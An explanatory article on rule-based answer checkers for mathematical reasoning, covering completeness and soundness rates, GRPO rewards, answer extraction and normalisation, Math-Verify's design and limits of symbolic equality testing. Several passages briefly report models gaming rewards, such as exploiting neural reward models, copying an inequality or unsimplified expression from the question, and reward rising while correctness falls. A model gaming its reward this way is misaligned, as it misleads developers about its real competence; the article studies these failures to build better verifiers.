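# Rule-based verifiers for mathematical reasoning: completeness, soundness, stability under optimisation and cost

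## What is a rule-based verifier, and what do completeness, soundness, stability and cost mean for it?

A rule-based verifier is a computer program that uses fixed rules, rather than a human or language model judge, to decide whether a response to a reasoning task is correct. For a mathematics problem, the program usually extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with a stored reference answer. For a programming problem, it runs unit tests, which feed the submitted code prepared inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Language model developers use these programs to measure how well a model reasons and to train it to reason better. Each check costs little and needs no expert, but the program may reject correct responses or accept wrong ones.

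*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), defines the verifier as a function, V(question, response, reference), that returns 1 to accept the response or 0 to reject it. Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, the reference answer is "1/2", and a response ends in "0.5". A program that compares the two strings character by character returns 0, while one that first converts both to numbers returns 1. *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of four widely used answer checkers by Xin (2026), divides the work into extracting a piece of text, normalising it and comparing it with the reference, and notes that each step is a design decision that can fail in its own way.

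The same rule-based verifiers score models on benchmarks and supply the reward in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as GSM8K (grade-school word problems) or MATH (competition problems), and a model's score is the share of its responses that the verifier accepts.

### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. When developers train on human preferences, the reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, replaced the reward model with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For GSM8K, the function compared the last number in the response with the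 reference answer and gave 10 points for a match and none otherwise. Earlier researchers had already trained models on mathematics in this way. The gains in *Tulu 3* were modest, with the smaller of its two main models improving from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported much larger gains in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from a model without any training on worked human solutions and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following a prescribed format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They didn't use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

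Their training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, with its variants, is a common choice for RLVR. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay out one round of it in four steps. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. The verifier scores each of them. The algorithm then converts each score into an "advantage", a measure of how much better the response did than the rest of its group. Finally, it makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. For response i in a group of n responses with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage is

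Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts 4 of 16 responses, each accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If all 16 receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

The damage from a verifier's mistake therefore depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose that all 16 responses are correct and the verifier rejects two of them over their formatting. A perfect verifier would produce no update, but here the two rejected responses each receive an advantage of −2.65 and the other fourteen each receive +0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this imbalance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a known bias of GRPO, in which questions that a model gets nearly always right, or nearly always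 wrong, produce larger advantages.

### Where completeness and soundness come from

The terms "soundness" and "completeness" come from logic, where they describe a set of rules for deriving conclusions from premises. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, soundness means that an argument is derivable only if it is valid, so no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Completeness is the converse, meaning that every valid argument has a derivation.

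Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, gave completeness and soundness a computational form. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited time that a statement is true. If the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier must accept with overwhelming probability. If the statement is false, the verifier must almost never accept, whatever strategy the prover uses. Checking must also be efficient, however long the prover takes to find the proof. Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, calls these three conditions completeness, soundness and efficiency, and describes soundness as a "security" property because it protects the verifier against an adversarial prover.

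One of Vadhan's examples shows how strong the guarantee is. A prover claims that two networks differ in structure. The verifier secretly chooses one of them, shuffles the labels of its points at random, and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. A capable prover can always tell if the networks differ. If they have the same structure, the copy gives no information about which one was chosen, so even the cleverest prover has only a 50% chance of being right. After twenty rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is below one in a million.

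No such theorem covers a rule-based verifier for mathematical answers. It is a fixed program that normally returns the same verdict each time it checks the same answer, so repeating the check does not reduce its errors. Researchers instead measure completeness and soundness on a sample of responses whose correctness they have established independently. Completeness is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and soundness is the share of wrong responses that it rejects. *Trust but Verify* (2026) likewise claims no formal guarantees for language models used as verifiers, and tests whether their verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The verdicts hardly did so on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions.

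Completeness and soundness change meaning when they are measured as rates. In a proof system, completeness requires only that every true statement have some proof the verifier accepts, and an honest prover may fit the proof to the verifier's format. A checker that accepts "1/2" and rejects "0.5" could meet that condition, but it rejects every correct response that uses decimals, which lowers its measured completeness. Soundness changes more, because in a proof system it must hold against every possible prover, while a measured rate is an average over the responses in one sample.

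*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that test only necessary conditions for correctness. Failing such a check is evidence of an error, but passing it shows only that none of the known failures occurred. Unit tests work like this. A program that passes ten tests may still fail on an eleventh input, so a test suite can accept every correct program and remain weak on soundness.

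### The rates, worked on 1,000 responses

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 responses, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. It accepts 516 of the correct responses and 4 of the wrong ones. The 84 correct responses it rejects are false rejections ("false negatives" in the literature), and the 4 wrong responses it accepts are false acceptances ("false positives").

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
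|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | accepted correct responses ÷ all correct responses | 516 / 600 = 86% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | accepted wrong responses ÷ all wrong responses | 4 / 400 = 1% |
| Precision | accepted correct responses ÷ all accepted responses | 516 / 520 = 99.2% |
| Youden's index (J) | TPR − FPR | 0.86 − 0.01 = 0.85 |
| Measured accuracy | all accepted responses ÷ all responses | 520 / 1,000 = 52% |
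| Correct share of the rejected | rejected correct responses ÷ all rejected responses | 84 / 480 = 17.5% |

TPR measures completeness, and one minus FPR, here 99%, measures soundness. The figures are realistic for mathematics, where Gupta and Joshi's survey includes rule-based checkers with similar precision and recall. A model whose true accuracy is 60% would score 52% on a benchmark that used this verifier.

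The 84 false rejections can be measured against all correct responses or against all rejected responses. They are 14% of the 600 correct responses and 17.5% of the 480 rejected ones. The second figure depends heavily on how good the model is, so an audit of rejected responses alone cannot establish TPR. If TPR stays at 86% and FPR at 1%, but only 100 of the 1,000 responses are correct, the verifier rejects 905 responses, of which 14, or about 1.5%, are correct. If 900 are correct, it rejects 225, of which 126, or 56%, are correct. As a model improves in training, a growing share of the penalties therefore falls on correct work, even though the verifier has not changed.

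Precision also depends on the model being graded. It is 90.5% for the model with 100 correct responses and 99.9% for the one with 900, so high precision can come from a strong model as much as from a careful verifier.

J does not depend on the share of correct responses, as long as TPR and FPR stay fixed. The statistician Youden proposed it in 1950, and Rad and colleagues use it to express how well a verifier separates correct from wrong responses. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR and an FPR of 100% and hence a J of 0, the same as one that tosses a coin. Below 0, the verifier accepts wrong responses more readily than correct ones. J also links true and measured accuracy:

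measured accuracy = FPR + J × true accuracy

In the example, the reported accuracy is 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.52. If the verifier has the same TPR and FPR for two models, a ten-point gap in their true accuracy shrinks to 8.5 points in reported accuracy. Rad and colleagues show that J also governs learning when errors are random. However, J cannot replace TPR and FPR, because verifiers with the same J can make different errors. A verifier with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 14% also has a J of 0.85, but on the same 1,000 responses it would accept 594 correct and 56 wrong ones, giving a reported accuracy of 65% and a precision of only 91.4%.

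All of this assumes that the verifier returns a verdict, but real programs also crash or run out of time. The share of inputs on which a verifier returns a verdict is its verdict rate (Xin calls it "coverage"). Xin insists on separating crashes from rejections, because otherwise a verifier that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have an FPR of zero. One checker in the audit returned a verdict on 87.3% of a set of correct, rewritten answers and accepted every answer it judged. Its TPR is 100% over the answers it judged and 87.3% over the whole set. A training loop must still assign a reward when there is no verdict, and if that reward is 0, a crash on a correct answer has the same effect as a false rejection.

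### Random and systematic errors

The table does not show which 84 correct responses the verifier rejected. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the response, such as the format of the answer, a particular keyword, or how close a wrong number is to the right one. If the errors in the example are random, every correct response has the same 14% chance of being rejected. If they are systematic, the 84 might be exactly the responses that gave a decimal where the reference answer was a fraction.

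Systematic error can reverse a benchmark ranking. Suppose the model with a true accuracy of 60% writes 14% of its correct answers as decimals, which the verifier rejects, so it scores 52%. A second model with a true accuracy of 56% always writes fractions, has no correct answers rejected, and scores a little over 56%. The formula above does not help here because the two models no longer have the same TPR.

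The distinction between systematic and random error also matters in training. A model can learn to avoid or trigger a systematic error, because something in its own output causes the error, but it cannot learn to control a random one. Egashira and colleagues therefore treat error rates as constant under random noise but liable to drift under systematic error. Strictly speaking, nearly all errors of a rule-based verifier are systematic, because a deterministic program decides based on the text it is given. Random error is a simplifying assumption, which can be fair when the features that cause errors are scattered across questions and responses and the model has no easy way to control them.

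### What counts as correct

Every rate above depends on a decision about which responses are correct, and Gupta and Joshi point out that this "is already a choice". Most mathematical verifiers check only the final answer. Guo and colleagues did the same in training and put no constraint on the reasoning that led to the answer. If a correct response must also have valid reasoning, accepting a right answer that rests on a faulty argument is a false acceptance.

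Suppose that 100 of the 600 correct answers in the example rest on invalid reasoning. The verifier does not check reasoning, so assume it accepts 86 of them, the same rate as for the other correct answers. If a response must also have valid reasoning to count as correct, there are 500 correct responses, of which the verifier accepts 430, and 500 wrong ones, of which it accepts 90. TPR is still 86%, but FPR rises from 1% to 18%, precision falls from 99.2% to 82.7%, and J falls from 0.85 to 0.68, although the program and its verdicts are unchanged. A claim that a verifier is sound therefore means little unless it specifies what counts as correct.

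### Stability and cost

Low error rates on a fixed sample don't establish that a verifier is stable under optimisation or that its cost is acceptable. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study verifiers that check each step of an argument. They warn that a low error rate on a fixed distribution of arguments is "not secure against adaptive use", because a model that learns of a rejection can change the offending step and try again until something passes. By then, its arguments may no longer resemble those on which the verifier was measured. Training applies the same pressure through the reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that the reward can rise while correctness falls, and that developers generally can't identify the accepted errors from what they observe during RLVR. Cost matters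 because every response at every training step needs a reward. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, which required about 5.3 million verdicts. At five seconds each, the time limit that Xin set in the audit, a single processor would need about 308 days. Using parallel machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Guo and colleagues said slow evaluation was why they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering. A more accurate verifier may therefore be too slow or too expensive to use, and Egashira and colleagues write that developers usually train with a cheaper, imperfect one instead.

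## How does a program decide that two mathematical answers are the same?

A rule-based verifier extracts the answer from the response, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer. The comparison is usually a series of tests, from plain string comparison to computer algebra.

### Extracting the final answer

Many benchmarks ask the model to put its final answer in a box, using the command `\boxed{...}` from LaTeX, the markup language for typesetting formulas. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, a search that stops at the first closing brace returns only `\frac{1`. The example code in NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers for the company's reinforcement learning framework NeMo Gym, therefore counts braces until they balance. The code also takes the last box, since a model may box an intermediate result or an answer it later revises. Hugging Face's *Releases* describe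 a related bug in an early version of Math-Verify, the company's answer-checking library. When a response boxed 1 and then boxed 2 as a correction, the library read the answer as the pair 1, 2.

Other checkers look for a phrase. In one version of GSM8K in the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, the strict extraction rule accepts only "The answer is" followed by a number. Suppose the reference answer is 18 and a response ends "so she earns 18 dollars a day". The strict rule finds no answer, so the verifier rejects the response without comparing its number with the reference. The harness also has a flexible rule, which takes the last number in the text. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied both rules to the same saved outputs from three configurations of a model. The strict rule found no answer in 227 to 266 test outputs per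 configuration, while the flexible rule failed on at most one.

The harness's plain GSM8K task uses a different strict rule, which looks for "####" followed by a number and otherwise returns "[invalid]", according to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026). *vSkipper* (2026), which tests a way of skipping some of a model's layers to save computation, found that this rule and the flexible one failed on different models. The strict rule returned "[invalid]" for "#### \$21" because of the dollar sign, and it extracted no answer from about a fifth of the original model's responses. The modified model tended to add a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and the flexible rule then extracted 95 as the answer. As a result, the modified model appeared 5.53 points worse than the original under flexible extraction and 5.31 points better under strict extraction. *vSkipper* therefore used the strict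 rule wherever that rule found an answer and the flexible rule elsewhere.

The effect on a single model's score can be even larger. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored one set of Qwen3-8B responses to 1,319 GSM8K questions in three ways. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.37%, taking the number after "####" gave 87.87%, and a loose search for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

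Developers disagree about whether to fall back on the last number when the expected marker is missing. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) rules this out for MATH because a digit somewhere in the reasoning may match the reference answer by chance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, also argues for reading only the boxed answer. The fallback nearly always returns a number, but it may be an intermediate one, and returning it hides that the response was malformed or cut off. In one evaluation described in the guide, cutting off the model's thinking at 512 tokens and using a loose fallback produced a misleadingly low score. The corrected evaluation showed that the model had almost nothing left to learn on the task.

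The fallback reduces false rejections but adds false acceptances, so the better choice depends on what the verifier is for. The fallback suits a benchmark of mathematical ability, where a correct answer shouldn't get zero credit because a phrase is missing. In training, the strict rule is better because the model can learn to box its answers and isn't rewarded for a digit that happens to match. With either rule, NVIDIA advises keeping extraction separate from comparison, so that developers can tell a missing answer from a wrong one.

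### Normalising the text

Normalisation removes differences in notation that have no mathematical meaning. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) made this easier by writing the reference answers to fixed conventions, with probabilities as simplified fractions, polynomials in decreasing degree and no multiplication sign in terms such as 5x. Their checker ignores spaces, allows units to be present or absent, and treats the various LaTeX commands for a fraction as equivalent. They expected these rules to cover nearly all equivalent forms found in practice.

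The function `is_equiv` compares two strings "up to differences of formatting" in units, fractions, square roots and superfluous LaTeX, according to AG2's documentation for a reused version. It does no arithmetic, so it fails to match 0.25 with 1/4. It matches 0.5 with 1/2 only because it rewrites both as `\frac{1}{2}`, using a special rule for the exact string "0.5". Hugging Face packages the same checker as *Competition MATH*, with a warning that it suits only datasets in the MATH format.

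Each rewriting rule treats some difference in the text as irrelevant, which can be a mistake. Deleting commas correctly turns "1,000" into 1000, but it also turns the list "1,2" into the number 12. NVIDIA therefore recommends removing only the differences declared irrelevant in the task. *Entropy Regularization* normalises both answers under two independent conventions and accepts a match under either. This accepts more correct answers, but it can also accept more wrong ones.

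### The cascade of comparisons

After normalisation, a typical checker starts with the comparison that needs the least computation and tries another only if the result is inconclusive. The pseudocode below is close to the procedure in *Entropy Regularization*, with rules for sets and inequalities modelled on Math-Verify.

```
verify(response, reference):
    a = extract(response)              # contents of the last \boxed{...}
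    if a is missing: return 0
    a = normalise(a)
    r = normalise(reference)

    # Stage 1: exact string
    if a == r: return 1

    # Stage 2: numbers (decimals and simple fractions)
    if a and r can both be read as numbers:
        return 1 if |a - r| <= 0.000001, else 0

    # Stage 3: symbolic algebra, limited to 5 seconds
    A = parse(a)
    R = parse(r)
    if parsing fails or time runs out: return "no verdict"
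    if A and R are both sets or intervals:
        return 1 if they have the same elements, else 0
    if R is an inequality and A is an interval:
        return 1 if A is the solution set of R, else 0
    if R is an interval and A is an inequality: return 0
    return 1 if simplify(A - R) is 0, else 0
```

Here is how the cascade handles four pairs of answers, with the last one run in both directions.

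| Response | Reference | Exact string | Number | Symbolic algebra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | differs | equal | not reached | accept |
| 12/36 | 1/3 | differs | equal | not reached | accept |
| {1,2,3,4} | {1,3} ∪ {2,4} | differs | not numbers | same four elements | accept |
| (1,2) | 1 < x < 2 | differs | not numbers | interval solves the inequality | accept |
| 1 < x < 2 | (1,2) | differs | not numbers | rule forbids this direction | reject |

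Other programs decide the same pairs differently or at other stages. The original MATH checker accepts 0.5 for 1/2 at the string stage because of its special rule. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares MATH answers as numbers only when both are plain numerals, so it counts `\frac{1}{2}` and 0.5 as different answers. It acknowledges that this rule may mislabel some equivalent forms. A program can compare 12/36 and 1/3 without a tolerance by cross-multiplying, since 12 × 3 = 36 × 1. But the cascade that Xin audited returned no verdict on any of 2,062 unreduced fractions because its parser failed on them, while Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted them all.

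The number stage needs a tolerance because computers store most decimals approximately and models round their answers. NVIDIA's example accepts two numbers if they differ by at most one millionth, either in absolute terms or relative to the larger of the two. If the tolerance is too large, the program accepts wrong numbers close to the right one. NVIDIA also warns against reading numbers with Python's `eval()` function, which would run the model's text as code.

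A program can use symbolic algebra to recognise that answers such as x(x + 1) and x² + x are the same. It parses both strings into expressions, subtracts one from the other, and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's mathematical model Minerva, did this with SymPy, an open-source algebra library for Python. Adding the symbolic check to exact string matching raised the measured accuracy on MATH by about 1%.

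The parser can fail before any algebra begins. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures of an older checker, which reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0 and could not parse matrices or "100%". It also failed to match 7√(1/2) with 7√0.5 because it could not evaluate the two expressions numerically.

### Math-Verify and the order of its arguments

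Hugging Face wrote Math-Verify to replace checkers of this kind, and several training frameworks now use it. According to the *Math-Verify* documentation, the library searches the response with a list of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and prefers later matches to earlier ones. It returns the first match it can convert into a SymPy expression. It then compares the answers using roughly the cascade above, with separate rules for matrices, sets, intervals and inequalities.

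Users can set the library to extract LaTeX, plain expressions such as 1/2, or literal strings such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The LaTeX setting only finds LaTeX inside a recognised environment, such as dollar signs or a box. Xin found that the LaTeX and plain-expression settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of pairs that were equivalent by construction.

In its documentation, Hugging Face recommends stricter settings for training than for evaluation. By default, the library repairs common errors and reads "frac13" as 1/3, for example. For rewards, Hugging Face advises turning off the repair of malformed operators so that the model has to produce valid LaTeX.

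The comparison function is `verify(gold, answer)`, where "gold" is the reference, and swapping the two arguments can change the verdict. The function accepts the interval (1,2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. This is deliberate, because a model asked to solve an inequality could copy it from the question instead, and a symmetric check would accept the copy, which has the same solutions as the reference interval. Users can switch this precaution off to allow both directions. The function also accepts a chain such as a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 when the reference is 101, but rejects 101 when the reference is the chain.

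If a developer swaps the arguments by mistake, the precaution rejects a correctly solved inequality whose reference is in inequality form and accepts a copied inequality. Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, had the arguments in the wrong order until *Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025) corrected them. The same correction removed a worse fault, which gave any response a reward of 1 when the program failed to parse the reference answer. The corrected version gives no reward in such cases and leaves the example out of training.

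### Equivalence checks in training frameworks

One of the mathematics environments in NVIDIA's NeMo Gym calls Math-Verify. The environment wraps the reference answer in a box and reads it as LaTeX, searches the response for both LaTeX and plain expressions, and converts the result into a reward of 1 or 0. The check runs in a separate process that the framework can kill, because symbolic simplification may hang on some expressions. Developers can have a language model judge the answer as a fallback.

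Frameworks that use Math-Verify differ in what they do when it returns no result. *MathRubric*, part of a library for building training environments, gives a reward of 0 if the response can't be parsed or the check takes longer than five seconds. The *TRL documentation* for an earlier version of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, shows an accuracy reward that compared unparseable answers as normalised text. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, version 1.3.0 skips the example if it can't parse the reference. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library compares plain strings if Math-Verify isn't installed, so whether a training script rewards or penalises an answer of 0.5 when the reference is 1/2 can depend on which computer runs it.

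### Why no checker can be perfect

Better parsers and more rules would remove many of these failures, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can achieve. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether the expression equals zero for all real values of x. The class consists of expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2, x and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions by adding, subtracting, multiplying and nesting one function inside another. Two expressions f and g are equal exactly when f − g is zero, so equality in this class is undecidable too.

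Davis, Putnam and Robinson had shown by 1961 that no algorithm can decide whether an equation built with addition, multiplication and powers has a solution in whole numbers. Richardson's proof carries this result over to real numbers with the sine function, since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. He used it to convert each equation into an expression G(x) that is negative somewhere if the equation has a solution and never negative if it has none. The expression |G(x)| − G(x) is zero for every x exactly when G is never negative, and so exactly when the equation has no solution. A program that could recognise every expression equal to zero could therefore decide which of these equations have solutions, which no algorithm can do.

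Any checker for this class that always halts must therefore return a wrong verdict, or no verdict, on some pairs. Adding rules can reduce how many of these pairs a user is likely to meet, but cannot eliminate them all.

Few competition answers resemble Richardson's constructions, and many are single numbers with no variable, to which the theorem doesn't apply. For a large class of such constants, Richardson later described a procedure for testing equality that always finishes if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. The theorem is more useful as a warning about interpreting a simplifier's output. If the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero, they are equal, provided that the program parsed them correctly and the algebra is sound. If the simplifier stops at something other than zero, it may only have missed an identity, and a checker that treats that result as proof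 that the expressions differ will reject some correct answers.

Numerical evaluation has the opposite weakness. If two expressions have clearly different values at some point, they are different, but close agreement does not prove that they are equal, however many digits match. For example, e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, which is too small a difference to detect with ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits.

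### Polynomials and the Schwartz–Zippel test

For polynomials, equality is decidable. A program can expand both expressions and compare coefficients, although this may be slow, since a product of 50 factors such as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1)… expands into 2⁵⁰ terms, or about a quadrillion. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, named after Jacob Schwartz and Richard Zippel, justifies a faster random test:

1. Choose a finite set S of numbers.
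2. Draw a value for each variable independently and uniformly at random from S.
3. Evaluate both polynomials at that point, and accept if the values are equal.

Equal polynomials have equal values everywhere, so the test never rejects a correct answer. If the polynomials differ, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of some total degree d, and the lemma states that

P(the test accepts) ≤ d / |S|

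where |S| is the number of elements in S. With one variable the reason is simple: a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the values in S can produce a false match. The lemma extends the bound to any number of variables.

If d = 10 and S contains 1,000,000 numbers, the test accepts a wrong polynomial with probability at most 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. A second, independent draw reduces the bound to one in ten billion. For example, the common wrong expansion x² + y² differs from (x + y)² by 2xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. If S is the set of whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, the probability of this is about two in a million, just under the bound for d = 2.

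Like soundness in a proof system, this guarantee holds even for a wrong polynomial chosen by an adversary who doesn't know the random values in advance. But the calculations must be exact. The tenth power of a number near one million has about 60 digits, and rounding could make different values look equal or equal values look different.

The test's guarantee also doesn't cover expressions that aren't polynomials. The expressions x and |x| have the same value at every whole number in S, so the test would always accept one for the other. It would accept sin(πx) as equal to 0 for the same reason.

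### When the question determines the answer

Even a perfect test of mathematical equality would not be enough to grade every response, because questions often ask for more than a value. Each row below gives a pair of answers that should count as the same for one question but not for another.

| Response | Reference | Question for which the response is correct | Question for which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
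| 10 cm | 10 | How long is the side in centimetres? | How long is the side in metres? |
| 3, 2 | 2, 3 | What are the roots of x² − 5x + 6? | What are the x and y coordinates, in that order? |
| 0.33 | 1/3 | What is the probability, to two decimal places? | What is the exact probability? |
| x² − 1 | (x − 1)(x + 1) | What is the product of x − 1 and x + 1? | Factorise x² − 1. |

If two questions require different verdicts on the same pair of answer strings, a function that receives only those strings will be wrong about one question, because it must return the same verdict for both. Math-Verify, for example, reads "10 cm" as 10, which is harmless only if the question specifies the unit.

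Some checkers use the form of the reference answer to infer what the question required. When the reference is an integer, the program documented in *math grader* skips symbolic simplification and requires a strict match. Otherwise, a model could answer "What is 37 × 43?" with "37 × 43" and be marked correct, because the expression equals 1591. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026), by contrast, accepts equivalent fractions and decimals for integer answers, though it does take the requested format into account, with rules for angle units, percentages, ordinals and matrices.

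A more reliable method is to store the required form or precision with the reference answer and check it separately. If a question asks for a fraction in lowest terms, the program can confirm that 12/36 equals 1/3, then reject 12/36 because 12 and 36 have a common factor. For precision, NVIDIA recommends setting the tolerance according to the task's units and expected accuracy instead of using one value everywhere.

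"Simplify" is harder to turn into a rule, because mathematicians have no single definition of the simplest form. In an example from the *MathRubric* documentation, the prompt is "Simplify.", the reference is 2(x + 3), and the response 2x + 6 receives full reward. Many teachers would also accept that response, but the comparison checks only that the two expressions are equal, so a model that copied the unsimplified expression from the question would also receive full reward.

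## How often do answer checkers reject correct answers, and why?

Common rule-based checkers reject, on average, between 7% and 14% of correct responses to competition-style mathematics problems and about half of those to general science questions. Figures of 38% and 46% in the literature measure different things. The 38% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, and the 46% is the share of rewritten reference answers that one checker rejected.

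### Recall on model responses

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets and generated 8,000 responses with four open models. GPT-4o was given each question and decided whether the answer extracted from the response meant the same as the reference answer. To check these labels, two people independently judged 1,000 examples, 200 of them from a general science set. Agreement with GPT-4o was high, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

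The audit covered three checkers. The one built into VERL, a training framework, mostly compares strings. Qwen-Math's checker and Math-Verify both parse LaTeX and can recognise equivalent expressions. The table gives each checker's recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the larger of the two models that write long chains of reasoning.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
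|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematical sets, so these programs rarely accepted a wrong answer. The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues report for rule-based verifiers is the figure for VERL's string matching alone. Parsing and algebra reduced false rejections from 14% of correct answers to 7% or 8%. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a similar result for MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, on which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones.

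A checker could avoid some of the remaining rejections with more algebra alone. For a question about the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon cross, the checker rejected n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, although it equals the reference answer, the binomial coefficient C(n,4). In other cases, the checker also needs the question. An answer of 45° is correct when the reference is π/4 and the question asks for an angle, but a program that sees only the two strings lacks the context to convert degrees to radians. Recall was much lower on the general science set, which includes physics and finance, where answers with units and words are more common. Qwen-Math's checker was also 11 points better than Math-Verify on that set, although the two were almost level on mathematics, so a ranking of checkers on one kind of question may not hold on another.

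These numbers are only as precise as the labels behind them. GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed on a few percent of the examples, which is not much smaller than the error rate of the better checkers. If a checker accepts 950 of 1,000 correct responses, and GPT-4o mistakenly labels as correct 20 wrong responses that the checker rejected, the measured recall is 950/1,020, or 93.1%, instead of 95%. The audit also can't detect correct answers that were rejected because the reference answer was wrong, since GPT-4o and the human judges both treated the reference as correct.

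### Stronger models and harder answers

Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on the two long-reasoning models and was higher on the two weaker models, which write short solutions. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve complex questions that weaker ones cannot, and that rule-based checkers often misjudge answers to those questions. They warn that this trend would require a better verifier for each new generation of models.

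If this explanation is right, recall can fall even if the stronger model writes its answers the same way as the weaker one. Suppose a checker accepts 98% of correct numbers and 70% of correct formulas. A weaker model correctly answers 100 questions with numerical answers and 10 with formulas, so recall is (98 + 7)/110, or 95.5%. A stronger model correctly answers the same 100 numerical questions and 50 with formulas, so recall is (98 + 35)/150, or 88.7%.

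The audit does not separate this effect from differences in how the models write. The long-reasoning models differ from the others in strength, training and response length, and they may also format their answers differently. Comparing recall only on questions that every model answered correctly would hold the type of answer fixed. If the gap remained, it would be due to how the models write.

There is some evidence that the type of answer matters. With the model held fixed, Math-Verify's recall fell from 95% on MATH questions to 88% on Skywork-OR1 questions. In training, unusual formatting and hard-to-compare answers both leave correct work unrewarded, but they need different fixes. A developer can change a model's formatting with a prompt or a few examples, but this doesn't make the answers themselves easier to compare.

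### The share of rejections that are wrong

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only responses that a checker had rejected. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to generate four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math, and checked them with Prime Verifier, a rule-based program common in training frameworks. It rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged each of these, and both considered 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct.

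A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 responses found one mistake. The review did not cover responses that only one of the two models had accepted. Some of these may also have been correct, so 38.5% is probably a slight underestimate.

That figure is still a share of rejections. The false rejection rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected, is much lower, and Xu and colleagues give enough information to estimate it roughly. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses, of which 774,000 were not among the rejected responses with a boxed answer. If Prime Verifier accepted all 774,000 and was right to do so, adding the 87,000 correct responses it rejected gives 861,000 correct responses, of which it rejected about 10%. If 100,000 of the 774,000 had no boxed answer and so could not be accepted, the rate is 11.4%. Both estimates are close to the rates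 that Huang and colleagues measured.

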